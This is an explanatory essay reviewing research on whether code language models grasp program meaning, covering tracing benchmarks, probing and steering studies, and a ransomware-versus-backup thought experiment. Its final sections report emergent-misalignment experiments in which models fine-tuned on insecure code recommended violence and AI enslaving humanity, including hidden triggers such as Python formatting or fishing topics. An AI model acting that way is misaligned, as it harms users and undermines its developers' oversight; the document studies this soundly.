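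The models' settings are another possible explanation. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can often choose how much. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro, and do not state how much each one reasoned. The prompt also told the models to output only the answer. If GPT-5.2's default allowed little or no separate reasoning, the model had to answer more or less at once, as GPT-4 did when it scored 63%.

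GPT-5.2 may have got only 80% of the altered inputs right because it did little reasoning. But it got 99% of the original inputs right under the same settings, so something else must have helped with those. The obvious candidate is that the published answers were in its training data.

Spiess and colleagues also tried a reworded prompt, which told the models to watch for errors and keep track of types, on the inputs that run normally. GPT-5.2 then scored 76.17% on the original inputs and 75.98% on the altered ones, so it no longer did noticeably better on the originals. It scored 99% only with the published program, input and prompt, and between about 76% and 80% when any of them changed. Perhaps the lower scores show what GPT-5.2 could do at these settings without relying on memorized answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.2 might well recall a memorized answer even when the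 instructions change, and the new prompt also led it to predict errors where there were none. Rerunning the altered inputs with more reasoning would show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the settings.

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Its result is useful mainly as a warning about benchmark scores, since its score on the original questions didn't distinguish it from Gemini 3 Pro.

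### When plus means minus

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the programming language itself. In their test, PLSemanticsBench, the model has to work out the final value of every variable in a program written in a small language similar to C. The prompt includes formal rules for what every symbol does. In one version, the rules swap familiar meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols, and only the rules give their meaning.

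For example, a program might set n to 1 and then add 1 for as long as n < 5. Normally n ends up as 5. If the meanings of < and > are swapped, the loop runs only while n is greater than 5, so it never starts and n stays at 1. A model that answers 5 has applied the usual meaning of < instead of the swapped one.

The results below are for short programs that people wrote, in per cent.

| Model | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
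|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its reasoning | 77 | 2 | 48 |

QwQ got 86% right with unfamiliar symbols, where it had to look up every rule, so it could execute a program from written rules. It got only 7% right when familiar symbols had their meanings exchanged. Thimmaiah and colleagues also found that nearly all the models could match a formal rule to its description in plain English, so the notation wasn't the main obstacle. The notation still made a difference, because QwQ got 71% right with exchanged meanings in a second notation that describes execution in larger steps.

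The paper's title is too broad to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least on short programs. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, even Gemini's score fell from 69% with the usual symbols to 39% when the symbols' meanings were swapped. The hardest task was listing every rule and intermediate state in order, and the best score on it was 35%, even on the short programs. That score is less bad than it sounds, because a model that got each step right 95% of the time would get only about 36% of 20-step traces entirely right.

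These results show where a model's answers come from, but reading + as addition is correct in every language that programmers commonly use. A model can make this mistake and still understand ordinary code, just as someone used to driving on the right can drift to that side in Britain and still know how to drive. The failure matters more when a program redefines something familiar or when a name suggests something the code doesn't do. For example, a function called "save_key" that saves nothing would probably mislead a model like QwQ.

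In an October 2026 follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked open models the easier question of whether a program would run or break one of the stated rules, and which rule. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 98% right on short programs with the usual symbols, 71% with exchanged meanings and 88% with unfamiliar symbols. Across all the models, though, unfamiliar symbols lowered accuracy more than exchanged meanings did, the opposite of the earlier result. The change of question probably explains the reversal, because some of the rule violations were misplaced keywords, such as a command to leave a loop where there is no loop. Such a command is still recognizable when plus and minus are exchanged, but not when an unfamiliar symbol replaces the keyword.

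### Every input, and the path not taken

Predicting one output requires following a single run, but deciding whether two programs are equivalent requires considering every possible input. *EquiBench* (2025) tests this with 2,400 pairs of programs, some equivalent and some not. One input that gives different results proves that two programs differ, but no number of matching results proves that they are equivalent. For example, two encryption programs could scramble every file the same way and still not be equivalent if only one saves the key. Spiess and colleagues cite EquiBench as part of the evidence that models' grasp of code is not robust on demanding tasks like this.

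*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could predict which lines of a program would run on a given input. It also tested whether they could change the input so that the program would take a branch it had skipped. The reasoning is that someone who understands why a program took one path should be able to send it down another.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best. On programs from CRUXEval, it predicted the exact lines 91.9% of the time and found a suitable input 94.3% of the time. It did both for 87.6% of those programs and for 55.3% of a harder set. Its failures included confusing two similar Python commands for splitting text, which is a gap in its knowledge of the language rather than in its ability to follow a program.

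Many models could do only one of the two tasks. QwQ 32B never predicted exactly which lines would run in the harder programs on its first attempt, yet found an input that reached the target branch for 53.2% of them. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that such a model adjusts inputs by rule of thumb without being able to predict what the program will do. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because any input that reaches the branch counts as correct, while a prediction fails if it gets a single line wrong.

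### Models that train on running programs

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), partly on records of Python programs running. Bender and Koller's argument supports this kind of training, in which code comes with its results.

Rahmani's *Debugging Code World Models* (2026) explains that these records list each line that runs with the values of all the variables at that point. The model is trained to predict the next line and the next set of values, which in effect trains it to fill in tables like the one for the CRUXEval function above. Rahmani measured its accuracy on CRUXEval's output prediction at 85.0%. Code Llama, a model of about the same size, scored 46% in 2024. The comparison fits Bender and Koller's prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways, so it can't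 show that the records caused the higher score.

Rahmani found that the model failed disproportionately on text, which made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the failures. He then tested programs that apply several simple functions one after another. With numbers, lists and other non-text data, the model got every problem right, even with five functions, though there were only ten problems for each type of data. With text, it got 75% right for two functions and 25% for five. It averaged 95.3% on the individual text functions, so if its mistakes were independent, it would have got about 79% right for five.

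Rahmani attributes this to how text is split into tokens. A dash followed by a full stop is one token by itself, but inside a longer text the two characters can end up in different tokens, so the model may fail to find them. A person with poor eyesight might make similar mistakes while knowing how to search a line of text. If he is right, a wrong output doesn't always mean that the model misunderstands what the code does.

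In another experiment, Rahmani had the model track the values of five variables as a program shuffled them up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because it had miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still got 90% of the final answers right after 128 shuffles.

### Writing good code and tracing it badly

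Gu and colleagues found that models that were better at writing code were generally better at tracing it too, with some exceptions. One was WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama with further training on material from OpenAI's models. This training raised its score on a test of writing short functions from 53.7% to 73.2%, but didn't improve its score on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what programs do. This is the result we would expect if the gain in writing code came from imitation.

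In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of imitation in the code that models write. They gave ten models half-finished programs to complete, then made edits that don't affect what the program does. One edit reversed the condition of an "if" statement and exchanged its two branches. Others renamed variables or changed the order of lines that don't depend on each other. Some edits led to incorrect code in more than 20% of the tasks. A programmer who understood the half-finished program would hardly notice most of these edits, so the models were relying to some extent on how the code was written.

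Models can also be better at explaining a solution than at writing the code for it. Zhang and colleagues had models explain how to solve contest problems and also write the programs. The explanations scored up to 20 points higher than the programs. Giving a model its own explanation before it wrote the code made little difference, while an expert's explanation helped much more.

A model that writes good code but traces it badly may still understand what it writes. Programmers seldom trace long runs mentally, because they can run the program instead. A programmer who writes dependable software but loses track at the fortieth step of a trace is like a mathematician who is bad at arithmetic, and few people would say that she doesn't understand her own programs.

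The kind of mistake a model makes when predicting what code does matters more than the number of mistakes. A model that makes more mistakes on longer runs is probably working through the code and slipping, but one that fails because a variable was renamed wasn't really reading the code. By this standard, GPT-5.2's results look bad, at least at its default settings, while Gemini 3 Pro's look consistent with reading the code.

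A model has to trace only one variable for a few steps to tell whether an encryption program saves its key before it ends. That is much easier than most of the problems in these tests, so a model that fails at 128 shuffles might do it easily. But good tracing isn't enough, as the man in Searle's Chinese room illustrates. A model could predict exactly what will be in memory at the last line and still leave out the step that saves the key, if nothing in the request or in what it has learned leads it to include that step.

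## What the inside of a code model represents

A model that correctly predicts a program's output may have followed the program's steps or used a shortcut that happened to work. Researchers often can't tell which from the answer alone, so they also look for traces of the steps in the model's hidden states.

### What a probe can show

To train a probe to tell whether a variable n is zero, researchers give a model thousands of short programs, save its hidden state at one point in each, and run the programs to find the true value of n at that point. They train the probe on most of these pairs of hidden states and values, then test it on the rest.

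The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. More powerful probes are small neural networks, which can do some calculation of their own. The standing objection to probing is that researchers may credit the model with work that the probe did. For example, if a hidden state contained only a copy of the program's text, a powerful enough probe could learn to run the program from that copy.

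An older control, by Hewitt and Liang, gives each word a random label and checks whether a probe can learn the random labels as well as the real ones. This detects a probe that can memorize anything, but it misses a probe that has learned to run programs, which would do badly on the random labels because running a program doesn't help predict them. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) introduces a control for this case.

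### A robot in a grid world

Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version uses an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers on some squares. Its five instructions are to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or branches.

Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids followed by a program, which was a random sequence of six to ten instructions. Each pair showed the world before and after the program ran. The model was trained only to predict the next token. Its training text showed where the robot started and finished, but not where it was in between.

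The researchers then had the model write a program for each of 10,000 new sets of grids. A program counted as correct only if it worked for all five pairs. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

To look inside, Jin and Rinard saved the hidden state from which the model chose each instruction, and ran the program to find out where that instruction left the robot. The probe had to recover three facts from the hidden state: which way the robot was now facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether there was an obstacle directly ahead. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

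score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

A linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%.

For the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10% of them worked. At one point it answered every request with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, but three quarters of the way through training only 25% worked. The share rose above 90% in the last quarter. The probes' scores were lowest in the middle period and climbed from there. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose together almost in a straight line (R² = 0.904, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This correlation doesn't show that either depends on the other, because two things that both improve with training can rise together independently.

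Every training program had at least six instructions, but the probes also did well on the states after one to five. For example, the two-layer probe got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time on those states. This suggests that the model wasn't just recalling states it had seen at the ends of other programs, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because a long program can end in the same state as a short one. The linear probe was noticeably better on direction after exactly six instructions, the shortest length in training, which suggests some recall. Accuracy on the robot's position mostly fell with each further instruction, as it would if the model were working through the steps and its errors were adding up.

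Jin and Rinard also suggest that the hidden states contain information about instructions the model has yet to write, but the evidence for this is weaker. Someone who knew the robot's current state perfectly and guessed that it would not change would be right about the state two instructions later 75.6% of the time. The best probe was right 77.3% of the time, and it did worse than this guess when predicting the state one instruction later.

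### The same instructions with different meanings

For their control, Jin and Rinard kept the model's programs and hidden states unchanged but changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". Another gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for instance, and "move" turned it left. The researchers ran the old programs under the new meanings, which sent the robot along different paths, and trained new probes to recover those paths from the old hidden states.

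If a hidden state holds only a list of instructions, the probe has to learn what they mean, and it should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another. If the hidden state already records where the robot is under the usual meanings, a probe for the robot's path under new meanings has to work backwards from the wrong position and should do worse. These are the scores at the end of training, in per cent.

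| Probe | Usual meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, so the probes can't have worked out what the programs do entirely by themselves. Swapping left and right caused only small drops, as expected, because the new path is roughly a mirror image of the old one and a probe can convert between them.

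The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because reassigning all five instructions leaves four that turn the robot instead of two, which may make its direction harder to follow. But that can't easily explain the whole difference. In the middle of training, when few of the model's programs worked, the probes did about equally well with the old and new meanings, and the gap opened as the model improved. If the new meanings were harder to track in themselves, the probes should have done worse with them then too.

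The control therefore answers the objection for part of the probes' success. Some of the 82.3% still comes from calculation by the probe, and the table doesn't show exactly how much. The control also changes only what the probe has to predict, so it can't show whether the model uses this information when it generates an instruction.

### How far the result carries

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. Nobody equipped this model to interpret tests, so the experiment is good evidence that predicting tokens can be enough to learn meaning, at least when the text includes inputs and outputs.

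The Karel result is weaker evidence about the models that people use to write software. The grid world has no variable names or comments, so the model had few shortcuts, while a general model could often guess what a function does from its name. Every Karel instruction also has an effect that the model could in principle work out from the text. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that real code rarely works like this. A program may branch on the contents of a file or the reply from another computer, and then the best a model can do is track several possible states and how likely each one is. For example, what an encryption program does depends on which files it finds and whether it can open them.

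Code World Model trained on records of programs' intermediate states, from more than 120 million functions according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). Finding such states represented inside it would therefore be less surprising than finding them in the Karel model.

### Equivalent programs and shared components

Some similar evidence comes from ordinary code. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied older models that learned to fill in blanked-out tokens in human-written code. One of their examples adds interest to a balance if i is less than n, and otherwise returns the balance. Reversing the test and swapping the two branches leaves the behaviour the same. Swapping only the branches changes what the code does, although the text looks closer to the original. The model's internal representation of the original was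 closer to that of the equivalent version than to that of the version that looked more like it.

The models had no information about what programs output, so they are a harder case for Bender and Koller's argument than the robot. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that programmers write for other programmers and so tend to express a given meaning in one natural way. A model that learns which code is natural therefore also learns something about meaning. When the researchers swapped the branches of an "if" statement and blanked out the comparison, the models could usually supply the opposite comparison. Replacing local variable names with names such as "var1" and "var2" reduced accuracy by at most about 4%. The evidence from distances between programs is still only a correlation, and reversing a comparison is about the simplest rewrite possible.

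Different programming languages offer another test, because the same idea is written differently in each. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo studied variable types, such as whole number or text. In each of three models, they found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that linked a variable's name to its type in Python, Java and Go alike. Probes trained to detect types in one language also worked in the others, with at least 95% accuracy in LLaMA 2.

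They then switched those heads off. A probe trained on Java still recognized Java types 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, but its accuracy on the other two languages fell to between 25% and 75%. So the heads carry information about types in a form that the languages share, and the models also hold some language-specific information. This result is causal because it comes from an intervention, but North and colleagues measured the effect on other probes, not on code the models wrote. Their abstract mentions function scope (which parts of a program can use a variable) as well as types, but they left scope for future work. Tracking a variable's type is also a modest task, since the program usually states the type right next to the name.

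### Features for bugs

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated whether a model registers that code is wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's hidden state into thousands of features, each a direction along which the state can vary. They had Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, solve short Python problems and looked for features that were more active before wrong solutions than before right ones.

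The best feature flagged 98.5% of the problems that the model went on to get wrong, and 70.3% of its flags were right. It may not be as reliable as the researchers say, because if the model failed on about 70% of the problems, a detector that flagged every problem would do equally well. AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, allows for this. The feature's AUROC was only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also read the feature before the model had written any code, so it can't have responded to a bug in that code. At most, it indicated that the model was likely to fail on the problem.

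The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model works. Strengthening a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing the feature broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%, which shows a strong causal effect. But without the feature the model tended to write only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be needed to write any code, correct or not.

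In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked each model whether a program correctly solved a given problem, yes or no. They then copied part of the hidden state from one such question into another, and trained a procedure to find the part that carried the answer across. This intervention is causal too, but it controls the model's verdict on a program rather than the program it would write.

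A probe on this part of the hidden state predicted whether Qwen's verdict was right better than the model's own confidence did, even when the researchers trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher. The advantage didn't hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b or for a different set of problems. Some signals of whether a program was correct carried over to different problems, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less useful for choosing the best of several attempts at one problem. This fits the suspicion that Gemma's alarm reflects the difficulty of a task rather than a specific error, such as a line that discards the key.

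### Features for security holes

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a web page that runs whatever a visitor types into it. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states correlate with the kind of vulnerability in the code, with different kinds forming separate groups.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared probes with interventions. They collected pairs of safe and vulnerable programs from Llama-3.1-8B, covering five kinds of vulnerability, and trained probes to tell them apart. The best probe for each kind was right 71% to 87% of the time. They then switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much each affected the model's preference for the safe version.

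Among the 256 attention heads with the highest probe accuracy, a head's rank had practically no correlation with its effect on the model's preference. The most influential head never ranked above 64th.

In tasks where the model risked letting an attacker plant code in a web page, 54.9% of its programs were vulnerable before steering. Steering the heads chosen by the probes lowered this only to 52.9%, while steering those chosen by the switching-off test lowered it to 17.6%. When Yan and Yao added a second direction, for correct code, the rate fell to 3.9%. For another kind of vulnerability, it fell from 64.7% to zero. But for programs that can be tricked into opening the wrong file, it fell only from 32.9% to 30.0%, and fewer of the programs did their job. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings using the same questions they report results for. With settings chosen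 on separate data, the combined score for safety and correctness still improved for four of the five kinds of vulnerability.

A model can contain features that affect whether its code is safe, and a probe alone is a poor way to find them. But vulnerable code is different from malicious code. A vulnerability is usually a mistake that the program's owner would want to fix, and well-made ransomware might not contain any.

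### Holding information and using it

A probe sometimes finds the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied this in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), using prompts that give each of several names a task, add some distracting text, and ask for the task of one name. In earlier work on gpt-oss-20b, a probe recovered the right task in 73% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. Programming requires the same kind of tracking, since a model has to remember which variable holds which value.

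Information about the right answer can affect a model's final scores without changing which answer it gives. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small example. Suppose the right answer is either A or B, and a model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model picks the higher score, so it always answers A, but anyone who looked at B's score could tell which answer was right. So when a model answers wrongly despite containing information about the right answer, it doesn't follow that the model knew the answer and failed to use it.

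Tests on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, showed no sign that the hidden state contained more information about the right answer than the final scores did. On the fully trained model's errors, a classifier that read the hidden state was right 14.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for one that read the scores.

They also pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the one the probe had found. This corrected 174 of 271 errors in the fully trained model, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. Early in training, the push towards the probe's answer had corrected only 3 of 324. Changing the hidden state can therefore change the answer, but it may do so through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use, as Campos and colleagues warn about their own method.

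Interventions can also fail even when probes succeed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that, on a task unrelated to code, interventions could not correct models' errors even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

Jin and Rinard contrast their control with an experiment by Li and colleagues on a model that had learned the board game Othello from transcripts of games. Li and colleagues changed the board position in the model's hidden states, and its next moves fitted the changed board. An equivalent experiment for the robot would change the robot's position in the model's hidden states halfway through a program and test whether the model wrote different instructions to get it home.

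The same experiment could be done with an encryption key. A probe might show that a model's hidden state records whether the program has saved the key yet. Suppose researchers changed that record to "saved" and the model then left out the line that saves the key. That would be much better evidence that the model writes the line because the key would otherwise be lost, not just because encryption code usually has such a line.

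## Knowing what code is for

A model might write code that saves an encryption key because the files would otherwise be lost, and still not understand why anyone wants them encrypted. That reason is the program's purpose, and it often isn't stated in the code.

### One routine in three programs

The same encryption routine, a self-contained piece of a program, can appear character for character in a backup tool, a privacy tool and ransomware, even though almost everything around it differs. The routine takes a list of files and a key and writes an encrypted version of each file wherever the rest of the program specifies. The backup tool could use it to protect copies of a company's records, the privacy tool to lock its owner's diary, and the ransomware to lock a stranger's.

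| | Backup tool | Privacy tool | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the files | The owner, in the settings | The owner, one folder at a time | The program, without asking |
| What happens to the originals | They stay where they are | The encrypted versions replace them | The encrypted versions replace them |
| Who can get the key | The owner or the company | The owner, with a password | Only the attacker |
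| What appears on the screen | The date of the last backup | A request for the password | A demand for payment |
| How the files come back | A restore command | An unlock command | After payment, if at all |

The routine carries out only the encryption, not the demand for payment, and the privacy tool does exactly the same to its owner's files.

A model that sees the whole program has plenty of cues to its purpose. Names and comments are the easiest to read but also the easiest to fake, because calling a program "backup" doesn't change what it does. Text on the screen is harder to fake, since ransomware has to tell its victims how to pay. The best cue is where the encryption key goes, because that is part of what the program does and an author can't disguise it just by changing names.

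Even knowing who holds the key isn't enough to tell ransomware from legitimate software. Many companies encrypt their employees' laptops and hold the recovery keys centrally. Like ransomware, this encryption software can lock a user out while someone else holds the key. It is legitimate because the company owns the laptop and the employee accepted the arrangement, but neither fact appears in the program. Developers' policies on dual-use code also have to account for facts missing from the code.

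### What nobody could tell from the routine alone

Someone who sees only the routine can work out that the files will be unreadable without the key, whether the encryption is sound, and what happens to an empty file, but not whose files they are, whether the owner agreed, who will hold the key afterwards, or whether anyone will ask for money. More skill wouldn't help, because the routine's text is the same in all three programs and gives no reader, human or machine, a basis for telling them apart.

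Probability theory gives the same result. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the odds that the routine comes from ransomware are

P(ransomware | routine) / P(legitimate | routine) = [P(routine | ransomware) / P(routine | legitimate)] × [P(ransomware) / P(legitimate)]

The ratio in the first square brackets compares how typical the routine is of ransomware with how typical it is of legitimate software. If it is equally typical of both, the ratio is 1, and the reader can judge only by how common ransomware is. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* that harmless packages outnumber malicious ones by about 73 to 1 on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. If the same odds held for file-encrypting routines, a reader who found one there should guess that its use was innocent, and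 would misjudge every routine that came from ransomware.

Real routines are seldom identical, and small habits of style can raise or lower the odds that a routine is malicious. A reader who relies on these habits learns what sort of person tends to write such code, which isn't the same as knowing what this copy is for.

A model that writes code has an advantage over one that only reads it, because the user's request often states the code's purpose. The question is then whether the stated purpose affects the model when the code stays the same.

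### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

Jan Betley and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), although they designed it to study something else. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the answer contains a security flaw, with no warning. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of examples as 6,000. In one, reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the user wants to copy a file, and the code copies it but also lets everyone who uses the machine alter the copy.

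The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Many of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against the helpful and harmless behaviour its developers had trained into it. The journal version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), gives the rates. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. On the unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original 0%. Some answers recommended violence, and one proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Nature Asia also reports that the effect appeared in other models, and that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

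Two controls make the experiment relevant to whether a model knows what code is for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, describes both. In one, the users made the same requests and got secure code. In the other, the answers contained exactly the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as needing flawed examples for a class on secure programming. The reason and the wording varied across examples. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the original questions.

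The classroom control suggests that the model registers intent, by an argument with four premises:

1. The answers in the two insecure datasets are identical, so any difference in the results must come from the requests.
2. The requests differ in whether the user wanted the flaw. Flawed code helps a teacher who asked for it and harms a customer who didn't.
3. Flawed code and violent advice look nothing alike, so a model that goes from one to the other must have connected them through something they share.
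4. The obvious thing for them to share is ill will towards the person asking.

If all four are true, the model treats the same code differently depending on whether it betrays or serves the user. Betley and colleagues similarly hypothesised that a teacher's request explains the assistant's behaviour without any malice, so the training doesn't push the model towards malice.

The first premise is hard to fault, since this is what a controlled experiment is for. The second is true but incomplete, because the requests also differ in their vocabulary and in how strongly they lead a reader to expect a flaw. That expectation alone could affect the result. Suppose the first token of a flaw has a probability p of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.5 after a request for vulnerable code. The training penalty, −log p, falls from 4.6 to 0.7, and the size of the gradient on that token's score, which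 is proportional to 1 − p, falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The classroom examples might therefore do less damage because the model already gives their flaws a higher probability.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, favour an explanation along these lines, in which a request for vulnerable code makes a flaw less surprising to the model. The request could hardly do so unless the model could tell flawed code from sound code. But the model only has to connect the flaw with the request, and needn't know what the user wants the code for.

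### What the training signals add

Giordani looked for signs of intent in the training process. He took a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not yet gone through the insecure-code training and gave it examples from both datasets. For each example he recorded the penalties on the answer's tokens and the gradient, which is the set of changes to the model's internal numbers that would reduce those penalties fastest. He then compared examples by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Examples from the same dataset tended to resemble each other, while examples from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were the same.

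Giordani argues that a model imitating only the surface of the answers would get nearly identical signals from both datasets, so the difference must reflect the intent behind the request. But the request affects the probabilities of any next-token predictor. Even a table of word counts could make a flaw more likely after the word "vulnerable", which would also change its penalties.

The finding that the signals were opposed may also mean less than it seems to. Giordani subtracted an average from the signals before comparing them. If this was the average of both datasets together, the subtraction would make them look opposed whatever the reason for the difference. With equal numbers of examples, and with a and b as the average signals from the two datasets, it leaves

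a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2

b − (a + b)/2 = −(a − b)/2

These point in exactly opposite directions, however small the original difference between a and b. Giordani presents the comparison as supporting evidence and says it isn't proof of a cause.

His own theory is that the insecure code weakens the model's earlier safety training, which lets older behaviour return. He found that the fine-tuned model and the version without safety training gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer about killing people, while the version with safety training gave it a much lower one. He also examined how safety training had changed the model's hidden states on insecure code and on toxic conversation. One of the three main directions of change for insecure code closely matched the leading one for toxic conversation. This is some evidence that the model groups insecure code with toxic conversation, which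 is closer to recognising harm than to understanding what code is for. But he didn't test the effect of changing the hidden states along that direction, so the match could come from something else that safety training altered in both.

Reddy and colleagues tested the link between flawed code and harmful talk more directly. They computed gradients for harmful answers that two fine-tuned models had given to non-coding questions, then compared them with the gradients for insecure and secure code. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, where chance would give 50%. Training on flawed code therefore pushes the first model partly toward malicious advice, and the second only slightly. But they used models that were already misaligned and compared flawed code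 with sound code, so we can't tell from their result whether a model distinguishes between two reasons for wanting the flaw.

### Sensitivity to purpose or to wording

A model that understood why the teacher wanted flawed code should write flawed code for the teacher and safe code for everyone else. Tan and colleagues tested classroom-trained models on programming requests that were not used in training, and the models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the classroom reason. The stated reason limited how far the effects of training spread beyond programming, but the models still learned to write flawed code.

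Some of the broad misalignment also remained. Tan and colleagues added one sentence before the original questions, saying that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. The classroom-trained models then gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the model without this fine-tuning gave none. The added sentence contained no request for bad behaviour, so the models weren't just following instructions.

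Dubiński and colleagues measured the effect with a longer prompt that mentioned a class and legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 models with classroom training gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven training runs, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the model that Betley and colleagues first reported on, the rate was only 0.3%, so the original control largely holds up there. The prompt triggered misalignment in GPT-4.1 even though it stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, the opposite of what the teachers in the training data had asked for. This counts against the intent reading, because the prompt resembled the training requests only in wording.

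Other triggers have even less to do with purpose. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training examples and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, the models seemed well behaved on the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues told them to format their answers as Python text, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Similarly, after training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer to 8.7% of complaints about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip. The model had linked a kind of behaviour to a topic, even though a fishing trip doesn't make bad advice any more appropriate.

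There is also evidence that meaning matters. Tan and colleagues trained models on the insecure code with an extra instruction before every example, then tested them without it, a method they call inoculation prompting. An instruction stating that the model's code often had a subtle error prevented most of the broad misalignment. A second instruction, with similar form and vocabulary but stating only that users often asked for code, didn't help. If any mention of programming were enough, the two should have worked equally well. The original classroom requests were also phrased in varied ways, so it is unlikely that a single stock phrase produced the result.

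Yet small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Calling the assistant "malicious" in the instruction removed nearly all the misalignment, while calling it "evil" was much less effective. After training with such an instruction, telling a model that it wrote secure code could bring back some of the misalignment.

Tan and colleagues also found evidence against the original argument. They trained a model on answers that showed only odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became misaligned on some of the unrelated questions. The answers were harmless, so ill will towards the user can't be the only reason the effects of narrow training spread. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still picks up a hint of malice from such answers. Another possibility is that any consistent departure from the assistant's usual manner weakens the rest of its training.

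The other result is that the instruction that worked best was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Under ordinary testing, it also protected the models, even though it gave an openly evil explanation for the same code. If a legitimate purpose was what protected the classroom models, this instruction should have made things worse. So the request only has to account for the flaw, and the reason it gives can be good or bad.

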